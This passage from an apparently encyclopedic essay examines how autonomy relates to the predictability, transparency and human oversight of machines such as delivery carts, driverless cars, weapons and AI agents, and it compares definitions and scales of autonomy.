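# Predictability and transparency of autonomous technical systems

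## The question and the terms it depends on

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions towards a given goal, in conditions its designers did not list in advance. Driverless cars are a familiar example. AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take many steps with software tools to complete a task, are a newer one. An automatic system, such as a thermostat or a lift, instead carries out a fixed response or sequence without an operator. The British parliamentary briefing *Automation in Military Operations* (POST, 2022) acknowledges that autonomy has no agreed definition. Wherever people use the word, though, they worry that if a machine works out its own actions, nobody may be able to foresee them or account for them afterwards.

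The British government's 2023 white paper on AI and the EU's AI Act of 2024 both define AI partly by its autonomy, and both treat human oversight as a safeguard. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that few people have examined what such oversight amounts to. If autonomy makes machines harder to oversee, lawmakers are asking for a safeguard that weakens as machines become more able to act alone. Whether it does depends on how autonomy affects predictability and transparency, and both terms have several meanings.

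### Three delivery carts

A hospital might use one of three kinds of cart to carry supplies to its wards. The line cart follows a painted line from the stores to the wards and stops if anything blocks it. The route cart is given a room number by a porter and uses a map of the building to plan its own route, steering round obstacles and choosing between lifts. The supply cart has only a standing instruction to keep the wards supplied. It chooses what to carry, where and when, and adjusts those choices as it learns from experience which supplies each ward runs short of.

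Staff specify every turn for the line cart, only a destination for the route cart, and only a purpose for the supply cart. The supply cart has a broader task than the route cart, but it also learns. Engineers could separate these two differences by building a cart that has the supply cart's broad instruction but follows a fixed set of restocking rules.

### Predictability

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, describe predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. They apply the term to correct results as well as errors, and they ask what people could foresee when the system was deployed. For example, an autonomous supply cart may be right to take a double load of dressings to the surgical ward before a holiday weekend, even if nobody expected it to.

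Whether the same route cart is predictable depends on who is predicting it. An engineer with its planning program, map and sensor readings could compute its route exactly. A porter who has watched it for a month can make a fair guess, but a visitor who meets it at a corner has no basis for one. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) write in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that a system's predictability depends on the system, the problem it faces, the result one wants to forecast and the forecasting methods one has. They also derive a formal measure from this account.

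Predictability also depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. The line cart is as predictable a year ahead as a minute ahead, as long as the floor markings stay the same. A nurse who sees the supply cart loaded and heading for Ward 6 can predict its next five minutes well enough, but its rounds next month will depend on what it learns from deliveries it has not yet made.

The most important distinction in the debate is between predicting actions and predicting outcomes. Predictability of actions is how well a given observer can say in advance which steps a system will take. Predictability of outcomes is how well that observer can say whether the result will be correct, safe or as intended. Either can be high while the other is low. Everyone knows each step the line cart will take, but a bed parked across the line stops it, so in a busy hospital nobody can promise that lunch will arrive.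 The porter cannot say which lift the route cart will use, but may be much surer that it will get there. Zhou and colleagues similarly observe that passengers in driverless cars cannot predict every action on a journey and do not need to, so long as they can predict a safe arrival. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) focuses on the limits of prediction, but it also acknowledges that people can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps.

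*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains that anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves but still had good reason to expect it to win. The entry then describes a second player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's move-by-move forecasts are the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random player. So for anyone who cannot calculate the whole game, a forecast of the outcome includes knowledge that forecasts of single moves do not.

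People can also foresee what a system will not do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board. Hospital staff might likewise not know where the supply cart will be at noon, but be certain that it will not enter an operating theatre, because the theatre doors do not open for it.

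A system can be predictable and still be useless. Zhou and colleagues describe a program for sorting consumer complaints that sends every complaint to a wrong department, so its failures are perfectly predictable. The same would be true of a cart that always went to the wrong ward.

### Transparency

Transparency is how far a given person can find out what a system is doing, how it works and why it acted as it did. Opacity is the lack of transparency, whether from secrecy, complexity or the way engineers trained the system. A person may know what a system is doing without knowing how it works, or the reverse. A screen on the supply cart that reads "Ward 6, lift B, 10:40" shows a nurse what the cart is doing, but not how months of deliveries led it to put Ward 6 first. An engineer at the manufacturer who has the line cart's complete program fully understands how it works but doesn't know where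 it is this morning.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons requires control interfaces to "provide transparent feedback on system status". In a commentary on the directive, Scharre (2023), an analyst at the think tank CNAS, notes that deep learning systems, which run on large trained networks, often have problems with transparency and explainability. A better status display would not solve those problems.

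Opacity, like predictability, depends on the observer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when someone could understand it but this user cannot, because the user lacks training, the model has too many connections to inspect, or its makers replace it before anyone finishes inspecting it. It is opaque in principle when no human, including its developer, can understand it. One example in the paper is a system that is allowed to rewrite its own program while running, so nobody can later be certain which code was in use. The route cart is opaque to most porters, but only in practice. The supply cart may be opaque to everyone if a large trained network drives it.

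The "why" in the definition concerns explanation. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) describes the common complaint that opaque algorithms do not provide explanations for their outcomes. Being able to explain what a system did does not guarantee being able to predict what it will do, or vice versa. A log may show that the route cart turned back because of a spill by the lift, even though no one could have foreseen the spill. Zhou and colleagues argue that passengers may come to trust a driverless car because they can tell from weather and road conditions whether it will cope, even if they do not understand the software that drives it.

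### Human oversight

Human oversight is the work of foreseeing, watching, correcting, stopping and reviewing a system, done by people answerable for it. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene when required. That definition covers the supervisor who follows the carts on a screen and can halt one, but leaves out decisions the hospital makes before a cart moves, such as which corridors it may use. These decisions belong in the definition because, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), real-time supervision may be infeasible where several models or agents interact, and people may have to set limits before deployment. Review afterwards belongs in it too, because it lets a hospital discover that one ward has been short of saline for three weeks although no single delivery looked wrong.

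According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an overseer needs causal power, meaning real options to control, override or undo what the system does, and epistemic access, meaning the ability to get and use the relevant information. Putting a person in the process does not guarantee either. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) quote an American delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgment. A porter who taps "approve" on every plan the supply cart produces is in much the same position.

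### The argument that autonomy weakens oversight

Stated in these terms, the worry becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The more autonomy a system has, the more of its behaviour its designers and users leave unsettled in advance.
2. Behaviour that nobody settled in advance is harder to foresee and harder to explain.
3. People who oversee a system need to foresee and explain its behaviour.
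4. Therefore, the more autonomy a system has, the weaker human oversight of it becomes.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a classic statement of the early steps in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that the possibility of an autonomous system making choices its programmers did not predict is "inherent in the claim that it is autonomous", and that this capacity grows with autonomy. His own conclusion is that at some point it becomes unfair to hold programmers responsible for results they could neither predict nor control.

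The way engineers contrast autonomy with older automation supports the opening premise. An essay from HIIG, a German institute for internet research, describes automation as largely a matter of thinking through all eventualities beforehand. Policy guidance from the MCDC, a multinational defence programme, similarly associates automatic functioning with fixed inputs, rules and outputs, and autonomous functioning with reaching goals in unpredictable surroundings. But if autonomy means only running without human input or supervision while operating, which is one part of Wood and Rebera's definition, then the line cart is highly autonomous on a night shift, even though the painted line settles every turn. "Unsettled" is also ambiguous, because the route cart's designers never listed its routes, yet the map, the obstacles and the planning program may together allow exactly one.

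Critics who doubt that unsettled behaviour implies poor foresight can cite Deep Blue, whose success was easier to predict than its moves. They can make a similar point about explanation. Because the route cart was heading for a goal, "the lift was out of order" explains its detour better than a printout of its calculations would. Defenders can cite Taddeo and colleagues, who argue that developers cannot account for every source of error or emerging behaviour, and that even a system free of mistakes may produce formally correct but unwanted results that nobody could have foreseen at deployment.

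Researchers disagree about how much foresight overseers need and what they need to foresee. Zhou and colleagues defend a strong link between oversight and foresight. They argue that keeping a person at the wheel for difficult conditions can make matters worse if that person cannot tell early enough when such conditions are coming. Yet a nurse can stop a cart that is rolling towards the stairs without knowing why it went there. Wood and Rebera maintain that people with well-developed judgment and a minimum of knowledge about what a system does can responsibly use one they do not fully understand.

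The conclusion follows only if "behaviour" means the same thing throughout the argument. If autonomy makes actions harder to foresee, but overseers need to foresee only outcomes, then each premise is true in one sense of "behaviour" and the conclusion still does not follow.

The conclusion might still be true for other reasons. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a work on the security of AI-written software, states that oversight becomes less reliable as agents gain autonomy, and attributes this to overtrust, fatigue from approving requests and declining skills. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) stresses machine speed and lapses in attention when people watch a reliable system for long periods. Even if a cart's behavior is perfectly foreseeable, its supervisor could grow bored and miss the one night it fails.

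Wood and Rebera describe a different kind of case, in which security staff use an opaque program to flag possible threats and it flags an unarmed person. Someone checks the footage, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same program were used in a weapon that engages targets by itself, the same mistake would lead to an attack, possibly out of radio range of anyone who could call it off. The program is equally opaque in both settings and its errors are equally hard to foresee, but autonomy removes the person who could catch an error before it causes harm.

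### A definition or a claim about facts

On one reading, the argument needs no evidence because autonomy implies unpredictability by definition. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify and choose targets without human oversight, and that is complex enough to leave some uncertainty, even when it works perfectly, about what it will attack and why. He includes the uncertainty to exclude automatic systems such as the Phalanx gun. Anyone who accepts this definition therefore accepts that autonomous weapons are not fully predictable. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares twelve official definitions. One of them, China's 2018 description of lethal autonomous weapons, likewise includes learning that goes beyond human expectations.

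A definition of autonomy can also build in weak oversight. Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament quotes the British government's description of an autonomous system as able to decide on a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control". But a system that does not depend on oversight may still permit it. For example, a porter can still switch off a supply cart that runs unwatched all night.

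On the other reading, the argument is an empirical claim about how machines turn out. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) says that autonomous AI systems "will tend to be more unpredictable" than passive ones, a tendency that could be strong or weak and has exceptions. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons also left the matter open in 2019, when it listed predictability, explainability and self-adaptation as possible characteristics of these technologies without linking them.

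Sparrow's 2007 paper contains both readings. He calls unpredicted choices inherent in autonomy, but then denies that autonomy can consist in unpredictability, because people normally regard smart bombs as more reliable than ordinary ones and because randomness alone would not make a machine autonomous. He settles on the claim that a more autonomous weapon *could* attack the wrong target, whatever the odds. He compares it to a child sent to assassinate someone, who might be more likely to kill that person than a bomb dropped from a great height, but might still not do it. This claim concerns what is possible, whereas a hospital choosing between carts needs to know how often each one goes wrong.

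The two readings also differ in what could count against the argument. Suppose trials showed that staff foresee the supply cart's deliveries better than the line cart's. This would be evidence against the argument if it is a claim about facts. If it is a definition, the argument would survive, because the supply cart would not count as autonomous, and the staff would have learned nothing about the cart itself. Engineers can try to weaken a factual link between autonomy and unpredictability, for instance by narrowing the conditions in which a system works, but they cannot weaken a link that holds by definition.

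The answer matters to lawmakers. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This rule makes sense only if people can oversee highly autonomous systems. The same work reports the concern that oversight may be fundamentally incompatible with AI agents, which "by definition" act independently. If the incompatibility comes from the definition alone, a manufacturer can avoid it by describing the product differently, but if it comes from the machines themselves, the law requires something that engineers may not know how to build.

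## How automatic and autonomous systems are told apart

Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have defined autonomy in many ways, and whether it implies unpredictability by definition depends on the definition used. Most definitions rely on one or more of five criteria: the machine works without an operator, copes with conditions nobody listed in advance, chooses how to reach its goals, chooses the goals themselves, or learns.

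In *The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use*, Sartor and Omicini (2016) separate three concepts that recur in these criteria. Independence is sustained action without outside direction. Cognitive skill is above all the ability to gain new knowledge. Cognitive architecture is how a system's internal workings mediate between what it senses and what it does. A machine can have one of these without the others, so people who agree on every fact about it may still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

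### Working without an operator

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes autonomy in its simplest form as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. The roboticist George Bekey adds that the machine should do this in the real world and for extended periods. A lift meets both descriptions. It also meets the definition that Sartor and Omicini quote from the US Defense Science Board, an advisory body. Under that definition, autonomy enables an action to be "automatic" or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing", so being automatic is one way of being autonomous.

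Few people would call a lift autonomous, though, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems* (2009) uses it as an example of a system that is merely automatic. The Academy distinguishes four grades:

- Controlled systems, such as an ordinary car, are under a person's full or partial control.
- Supervised systems, such as a programmed lathe, do what an operator has instructed.
- Automatic systems, such as a lift, carry out fixed functions without an operator.
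- Autonomous systems adapt, learn and can make "decisions".

The Academy places these grades on a continuum of steadily declining human intervention. Intervention does decline from car to lathe to lift, but not from lift to autonomous system, because lifts already work without operators. An autonomous system differs from a lift because it learns and decides, and the amount of human intervention does not measure either ability.

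Scharre and Horowitz avoid this difficulty by treating a machine's relationship to people separately from its complexity. A machine is semi-autonomous if it stops and waits for human input, human-supervised if someone can step in, and fully autonomous if nobody can. They report a different series of terms for complexity. "Automatic" machines, such as toasters and mechanical thermostats, respond simply to their surroundings. "Automated" machines, such as programmable thermostats and self-driving cars, follow more complex rules. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways "not directly predictable from an inspection of its code". A landmine is therefore automatic in its complexity, even though it operates without human involvement once a soldier has armed it.

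### Coping with conditions nobody listed

Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, uses the term "defence view" for the idea that an autonomous system carries out a planned mission and reacts to uncertainties without external control. By this definition a driverless car is autonomous and a lift is not, because an engineer could list every situation the lift's controls distinguish but not every arrangement of traffic the car might meet. Firlej and Taeihagh also place machines between automatic and autonomous according to how well they tolerate uncertain surroundings, how often they need an operator, and how well they respond to the various decisions their missions require.

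A mechanical thermostat would count as autonomous under this criterion, because it copes with storms and heatwaves that its designers did not list. It copes because one rule covers every temperature. The criterion works better if it is limited to conditions that call for different responses, where the designers did not specify which response fits which condition.

The rules of chess determine which positions can arise, so Deep Blue never faced a condition outside its specification, but its programmers had not written down its replies.

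### Choosing means and choosing goals

Under a stricter criterion, an autonomous machine chooses its own way of reaching a goal. The hospital's route cart does this, but the line cart does not. Taddeo and Blanchard draw on work by Castelfranchi and Falcone, who require an autonomous agent's behaviour to tend towards certain results. A landmine fails this requirement because it has no goal and only reacts to a trigger.

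If autonomy means choosing how to reach a goal, a system can have some autonomy even while a person operates it. The Royal Academy of Engineering observes that many drivers already hand over responsibility for their route to GPS. The device chooses the route, but a person still drives the car. A single lift, by contrast, has no operator but chooses nothing. In an office block with six lifts, the software has to decide which one to send, so by this criterion the group has some autonomy that each lift lacks.

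The strictest criterion requires a machine to choose its goals as well. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a person still picks a driverless car's destination and perhaps even its route. They add that some writers reserve "autonomous" for entities with intelligence and free will, which they think hardly makes the word clearer. Very little meets this standard. In the preface to Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (2015), a NATO volume, Brigadier General Henrik Sommer writes that truly autonomous machines exist only in science fiction.

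The British government has counted a system as autonomous only if it understands "higher-level intent and direction". Taddeo and Blanchard object that this standard is too high, because people may classify systems that fall short of it as automatic and so miss the ethical and legal problems those systems raise.

The distinction between means and goals is also unclear. If the hospital tells the supply cart to keep the wards supplied, taking saline to Ward 6 is a means to that goal. But if staff think of the cart as a delivery machine, it has chosen its own destination and therefore its own goal. Similarly, when a programmer asks a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and edits software) to fix a fault and it decides to rewrite a function, the rewriting is a means of fixing the fault but also a goal with its own steps.

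### Learning and internal states

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, define autonomy as a system's capacity "to learn what it can to compensate for partial or incorrect prior knowledge". Sartor and Omicini explain that nobody has to reprogram such a system when it encounters something new.

If learning is the deciding criterion, however, a thermostat can be more autonomous than a car. Scharre and Horowitz give the Nest thermostat, which learns from its household, as an example of an autonomous machine, but class self-driving cars as automated. The Royal Academy of Engineering uses driverless road vehicles as one of its two main examples of autonomous systems, but a car whose software stays fixed between updates does not learn as it drives. Such a car therefore does not fit the Academy's description.

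The timing of the learning also matters. Engineers may train a driving program on a large store of recorded journeys and then freeze it, so that it stops learning before anyone rides in the car. However complicated the frozen program is, it is still the one they tested. The UN's disarmament research institute, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, says that a system which continues to learn in use "is not the same system it was when deployed".

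Taddeo and Blanchard propose a test that does not depend on learning but on whether a system can change its own internal states without another agent's direct intervention. Internal states are the system's configuration while it performs an operation, such as the values in a neural network at a given moment. A landmine stays in the same state until someone steps on it, whereas an autonomous system changes state by itself in pursuit of a goal. A system that can also change the rules governing those changes is adaptive as well as autonomous.

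Systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn can both pass this test. Taddeo and Blanchard attribute unpredictability and lack of transparency to adaptability, which their definition allows but does not require. Someone who accepts their account can therefore call the route cart autonomous without implying that it is unpredictable.

They present the test as clear-cut and reject the British defence ministry's view that judgments of autonomy are subjective. But many lifts return to the ground floor after standing idle for a few minutes, changing state without anyone touching them. One could say that a timer pursues no goal, but a building manager might say that the lift goes down to shorten the next passenger's wait. Someone has to decide whether to describe the lift as having a goal before the test can give a clear answer.

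### Scales of autonomy

Many engineers prefer to grade autonomy on a scale rather than draw a line between automatic and autonomous systems. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), this approach began with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the best-known wording of the scale in 2000. At level one, the computer offers no help. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion. At levels seven to nine, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, always at level seven, only when asked at level eight, and only if it decides to at level nine. At level ten, it acts and ignores the person altogether.

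The upper levels of this scale therefore differ in how much the operator finds out. A machine at level nine is less transparent to its operator than one at level seven because Parasuraman and colleagues defined the levels that way. If someone used the scale to show that autonomy reduces transparency, part of the result would follow from these definitions.

For road vehicles, the usual scale is SAE J3016, which the American engineering society SAE publishes. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, explains the six levels of its 2018 edition:

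- **Level 0:** the driver does everything.
- **Level 1:** the car assists, for instance with cruise control.
- **Level 2:** the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road.
- **Level 3:** the car watches the road, and the driver may look away but must respond to a request to take over.
- **Level 4:** the car can bring itself to a stop if nobody responds.
- **Level 5:** the car needs no human input at all.

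These levels describe how duties are divided between driver and car, but people may not follow that division. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Chesterman notes that the car was in theory a level two vehicle, but that its safety driver appears to have behaved as though it were level three. The levels also don't specify how the software works. A car at any of the higher levels might follow rules that engineers wrote by hand or use a trained network that nobody can read.

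Researchers have recently devised similar scales for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that some grade an agent by its performance on tasks, others by its role and others by the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and distinguish five levels:

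1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user only resolves problems the agent cannot, supplies passwords and signs off on consequential actions.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

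Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary agent whose model, tools and surroundings stay the same throughout. A user asks it to help explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level one, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level five, the agent finds the data, analyses it and writes the whole report. Because only the user's role changes, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

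Under their definition, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy, while a far more capable agent that often asks for feedback has less. They accept this odd result. Their "user" may also be another AI agent, so a low level on this scale does not guarantee human oversight. A system could be at level two, in constant collaboration with its user, without any person being involved.

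Autonomy is also hard to measure separately from capability. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding more user involvement in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement it needs determines its level of autonomy. But a weak agent needs more help than a strong one, and any agent needs more help with hard tasks, so the result would partly measure capability.

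Level numbers are not comparable across scales. Feng and colleagues put collaboration between user and agent at level two, whereas Morris and colleagues put it at level three in a scale reproduced in *Defining AI Agents*. In 2012, the Defense Science Board recommended that the US military abandon levels of autonomy. Pittman cites researchers who consider discrete levels meaningless at best and dangerous at worst, but notes that others need them to compare systems.

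The EU's AI Act refers to levels of autonomy but provides no scale for measuring them. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so learning is optional. The Act's recitals explain autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. A lift also has this, but it falls outside the Act because it does not infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs. Article 14 requires manufacturers to match human oversight to a system's level of autonomy, so without a scale they must judge that level themselves.

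### Autonomous in some respects, under some conditions

In *Autonomie*, the philosopher Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019) sorts these definitions into three groups. He mentions an attempt to understand machine autonomy in terms of self-given rules, the root meaning of the word, but concludes that the definitions concern quite specific abilities.

Some definitions of autonomy concern self-sufficiency, mobility or automatic operation, meaning whether a machine can work without outside supplies of energy or material, move without guidance, or finish tasks without user intervention. The SAE levels of driving automation are in this group. As this kind of autonomy increases, users typically intervene less often and for shorter periods, and they give more general instructions. For example, hospital staff may give a robot a destination instead of specifying each turn.

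Some definitions distinguish autonomous systems from automatic ones by their relation to their surroundings, using the criteria of internal control, adaptivity and flexibility. Under these definitions, an autonomous system's future behaviour depends only on its internal states, including what its sensors register. It can carry out the same task in different situations, and different tasks in the same situation.

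**Learning, innovation and unpredictability.** Under these definitions, a system is autonomous if it can surprise us because it learns, behaves in ways its designers did not explicitly specify, or has states and laws unknown to us.

Gottschalk-Mazouz then gives a general form for every claim that a machine is autonomous: *x is autonomous in respects a under conditions b*. The respects may be positive, such as planning a route, or negative, such as not needing a driver. People usually leave the conditions unstated. A driverless taxi, for example, may be autonomous in steering, braking and choosing a route, under the condition that it stays on city streets its operator has approved. It is not autonomous in choosing its destination. Two people who disagree about whether the taxi is autonomous may both be right if they have different respects in mind.

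The formula also explains why machines are so hard to rank on a single scale, since one may be autonomous in more respects while another is autonomous under a wider range of conditions. In Williams and Scharre, Williams similarly proposes replacing "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions".

According to Gottschalk-Mazouz, a claim of this form places the machine in three sets of relations. The first concerns what it exchanges with its surroundings, and the second how users, designers and perhaps outside supervisors interact with it. The third is epistemic and concerns what those people know about it. He adds that this knowledge helps determine how they interact with the machine, which in turn affects its exchanges with its surroundings. A porter who knows that the route cart avoids crowded corridors may clear one for it, and so change where it goes.

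### Definitions that require surprise

Like Sparrow's definition of autonomous weapons, definitions that tie autonomy to surprise make autonomous systems unpredictable by definition. A system can surprise us only if we cannot fully predict what it will do, so we cannot fully predict any system that counts as autonomous. If a system's degree of autonomy is also the degree to which it can surprise us, it follows without any evidence that more autonomous systems are less predictable.

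These definitions make autonomy depend on the observer, because predictability does. The route cart is autonomous for a visitor but not for an engineer who has its program. If the visitor studied the program, the cart would stop being autonomous for them, even though the cart itself had not changed. The version that Scharre and Horowitz report partly avoids this dependence on the observer by specifying that the prediction is made by inspecting the code. But under that version, replacing a car's handwritten driving rules with a trained network could change the car from automated to autonomous, even if it made exactly the same journeys.

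A system that learns need not be surprising either, although Gottschalk-Mazouz finds learning and surprise in the same group of definitions. Suppose a family gets up at seven every day and likes the house at 19 degrees. Their learning thermostat will soon heat the house to 19 degrees by seven, as anyone in the family could have predicted. A definition that requires only learning therefore doesn't determine whether an autonomous system is predictable.

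NATO's glossary, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, distinguishes automated from autonomous systems partly by their predictability. An automated system follows predetermined rules "to provide a predictable outcome", while an autonomous system follows "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". Comparing the outcomes of one with the actions of the other is misleading, because a system like the line cart can follow predetermined rules and still have an uncertain outcome. Britain's 2018 definition is more careful, because it distinguishes an autonomous aircraft's overall activity, which will be predictable, from its individual actions, which may not be.

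Pittman outlines a measure of autonomy intended to work without access to a machine's design. An observer records the machine's actions, compares them with a table of how people perform the same manoeuvre, and counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. More changes mean a higher level of autonomy. This comes close to equating autonomy with surprising behaviour, which is a poor measure of independence. A car that drove exactly as a person would might receive the lowest level, even if nobody had helped it.

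### Four machines compared

The table applies the criteria to a push-button lift, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the rooms it cleans, a driverless taxi, and a coding agent.

| Criterion | Lift | Robot vacuum cleaner | Driverless taxi | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without an operator | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its approved area | Depends on how often it must ask for approval |
| Copes with conditions nobody listed | No | Partly: new rooms and furniture | Yes, in its approved area | Yes: programs its makers never saw |
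| Chooses its means | No | Yes: its path | Yes: its manoeuvres and usually its route | Yes: what to read, change and test |
| Chooses its goals | No | No | No: the passenger picks the destination | Partly: it sets itself subtasks |
| Learns in use | No | Partly: the floor plan | Usually not | Usually only within a task |
| Changes its own internal states | Disputed, if it has a timer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
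| Cannot be predicted by reading its code | No | Largely no | Yes, if a trained network drives it | Yes |

The lift and the coding agent differ most, because the lift clearly meets only the operator criterion, which the coding agent may fail. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) sets out five levels for software work, based on how authority is divided between people and AI, and the same agent could work at several of them. An agent that must ask before every command is less autonomous than a lift by the operator criterion, but more autonomous by almost every other criterion.

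A machine's autonomy does not by itself show how much oversight it needs. The vacuum cleaner and the taxi are classified similarly, although a mistake by the taxi could kill someone. Scharre and Horowitz make the same point with a toaster and a landmine, which are equally simple and equally free of human control once activated but differ enormously in risk.

If an autonomous system is defined as one that chooses its actions in unlisted conditions, the definition combines the second and third criteria in the table. The lift is then automatic, the taxi and the coding agent are autonomous, and the vacuum cleaner is autonomous within the narrow range of things that can happen on a floor. The definition does not require a machine to choose its goals or learn. It does not require unpredictability either, so people can find out whether the taxi is harder to predict than the lift only by studying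 taxis and lifts.

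## Following rules and setting rules: the comparison with human autonomy

"Autonomy" combines the Greek words for self (*autos*) and law (*nomos*). A driverless taxi may not be autonomous in this sense, because it follows traffic laws, its operator's limits and its passenger's choice of destination, none of which it made. It is autonomous if the word means choosing one's actions in conditions nobody listed. Engineers' definitions mostly concern more specific abilities, as Gottschalk-Mazouz concluded. Yet the root meaning still influences the debate, because people suppose that a machine that makes its own rules will do things nobody else can foresee.

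### From city-states to Kant

The Greeks first used the word "autonomous" for states that made their own laws instead of taking them from a foreign power. In *Autonomie und Automation*, Lenhard describes how the idea later passed from states to individuals. He finds an early case in Sophocles' *Antigone*, where the chorus calls Antigone *autonomos*. The king of Thebes has forbidden anyone to bury her brother, but she buries him anyway because she puts her own moral standards above the city's law.

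Immanuel Kant made autonomy the foundation of morality in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He calls a will autonomous when it is a law to itself, and heteronomous when it takes its law from something else, which may be the person's own wants. In his example, someone who thinks "I must not lie if I want to keep my reputation" is following a heteronomous rule, which no longer applies once they stop caring about their reputation. An autonomous person holds that they must not lie even if lying would bring them no disgrace.

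The rule also has to satisfy Kant's categorical imperative, which Kreowski (2018) quotes in *Autonomie in technischen Systemen*: act only on a principle that you could at the same time want to become a universal law. So a person who does whatever they feel like is not autonomous in Kant's sense.

Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) point out that the word "autonomous" is descriptive when applied to technology and normative when applied to human life. A patient's autonomy gives doctors a reason to ask for consent before they operate. Calling the hospital's route cart autonomous only describes how it gets around, and a porter who switches it off does not wrong it.

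### Regulating oneself and making one's own laws

Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that roboticists had lost an important concept by using the word "autonomy" loosely. He argued that in biology, philosophy, ethics and law, autonomy means making one's own laws and is closely related to having an identity of one's own. He wanted to reserve the word for a kind of robot nobody had yet built, one that makes its own laws rather than merely regulating itself.

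The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines is a clear case of self-regulation. Weights spin with the engine, rise as it speeds up and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The engine keeps a steady speed without an attendant, but an engineer chose the speed and designed the link between the weights and the valve. An engine that set its own rules would have to determine for itself what to hold steady and how.

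Smithers predicted that robots would need this second ability to deal effectively with the places where people live and work. These places have a stable large-scale structure but vary unpredictably in detail, so a robot often encounters situations it has never experienced. In a hospital, for example, the walls and lift shafts stay in place for decades, while the positions of beds, spills and visitors change by the minute.

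Experience since 1997 supports only part of this. Driverless taxis cope with city streets, which are full of new situations, but many of them use software that engineers trained and then froze. Even if the software made its own laws during training, as a defender of Smithers could argue, the taxi no longer changes them on the road.

Smithers had earlier used the word more loosely. *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007), a review of how artificial life researchers use the term, cites his 1992 description of autonomous systems as ones that perform particular tasks in real environments "reliably and robustly". On that definition, an autonomous system has predictable outcomes, whereas definitions that require surprise imply the opposite.

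Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, also takes biology as a model, but starts from survival and relates a system's intelligence to whether its behaviour helps to maintain the system. On his account, behaviour becomes more intelligent when the system can create and use representations, which need not be formal statements that are true or false. A cart that recharges before its battery runs down and draws its own map of the wards does a little of both. Even if engineers wrote its rules, it is closer to Steels's idea than to Smithers's. The reverse is true of a cart that rewrites its delivery rules every week but lets its battery die.

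Living things go further and produce themselves. Froese and colleagues call a system constitutively autonomous when it creates and maintains itself as a distinct unit, as a cell does, and behaviourally autonomous when it interacts with its surroundings in a stable or flexible way. No robot of the time met the constitutive standard, but so many machines easily meet the behavioural one that it threatens to make the concept of autonomy meaningless.

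### The objection that machines only carry out given rules

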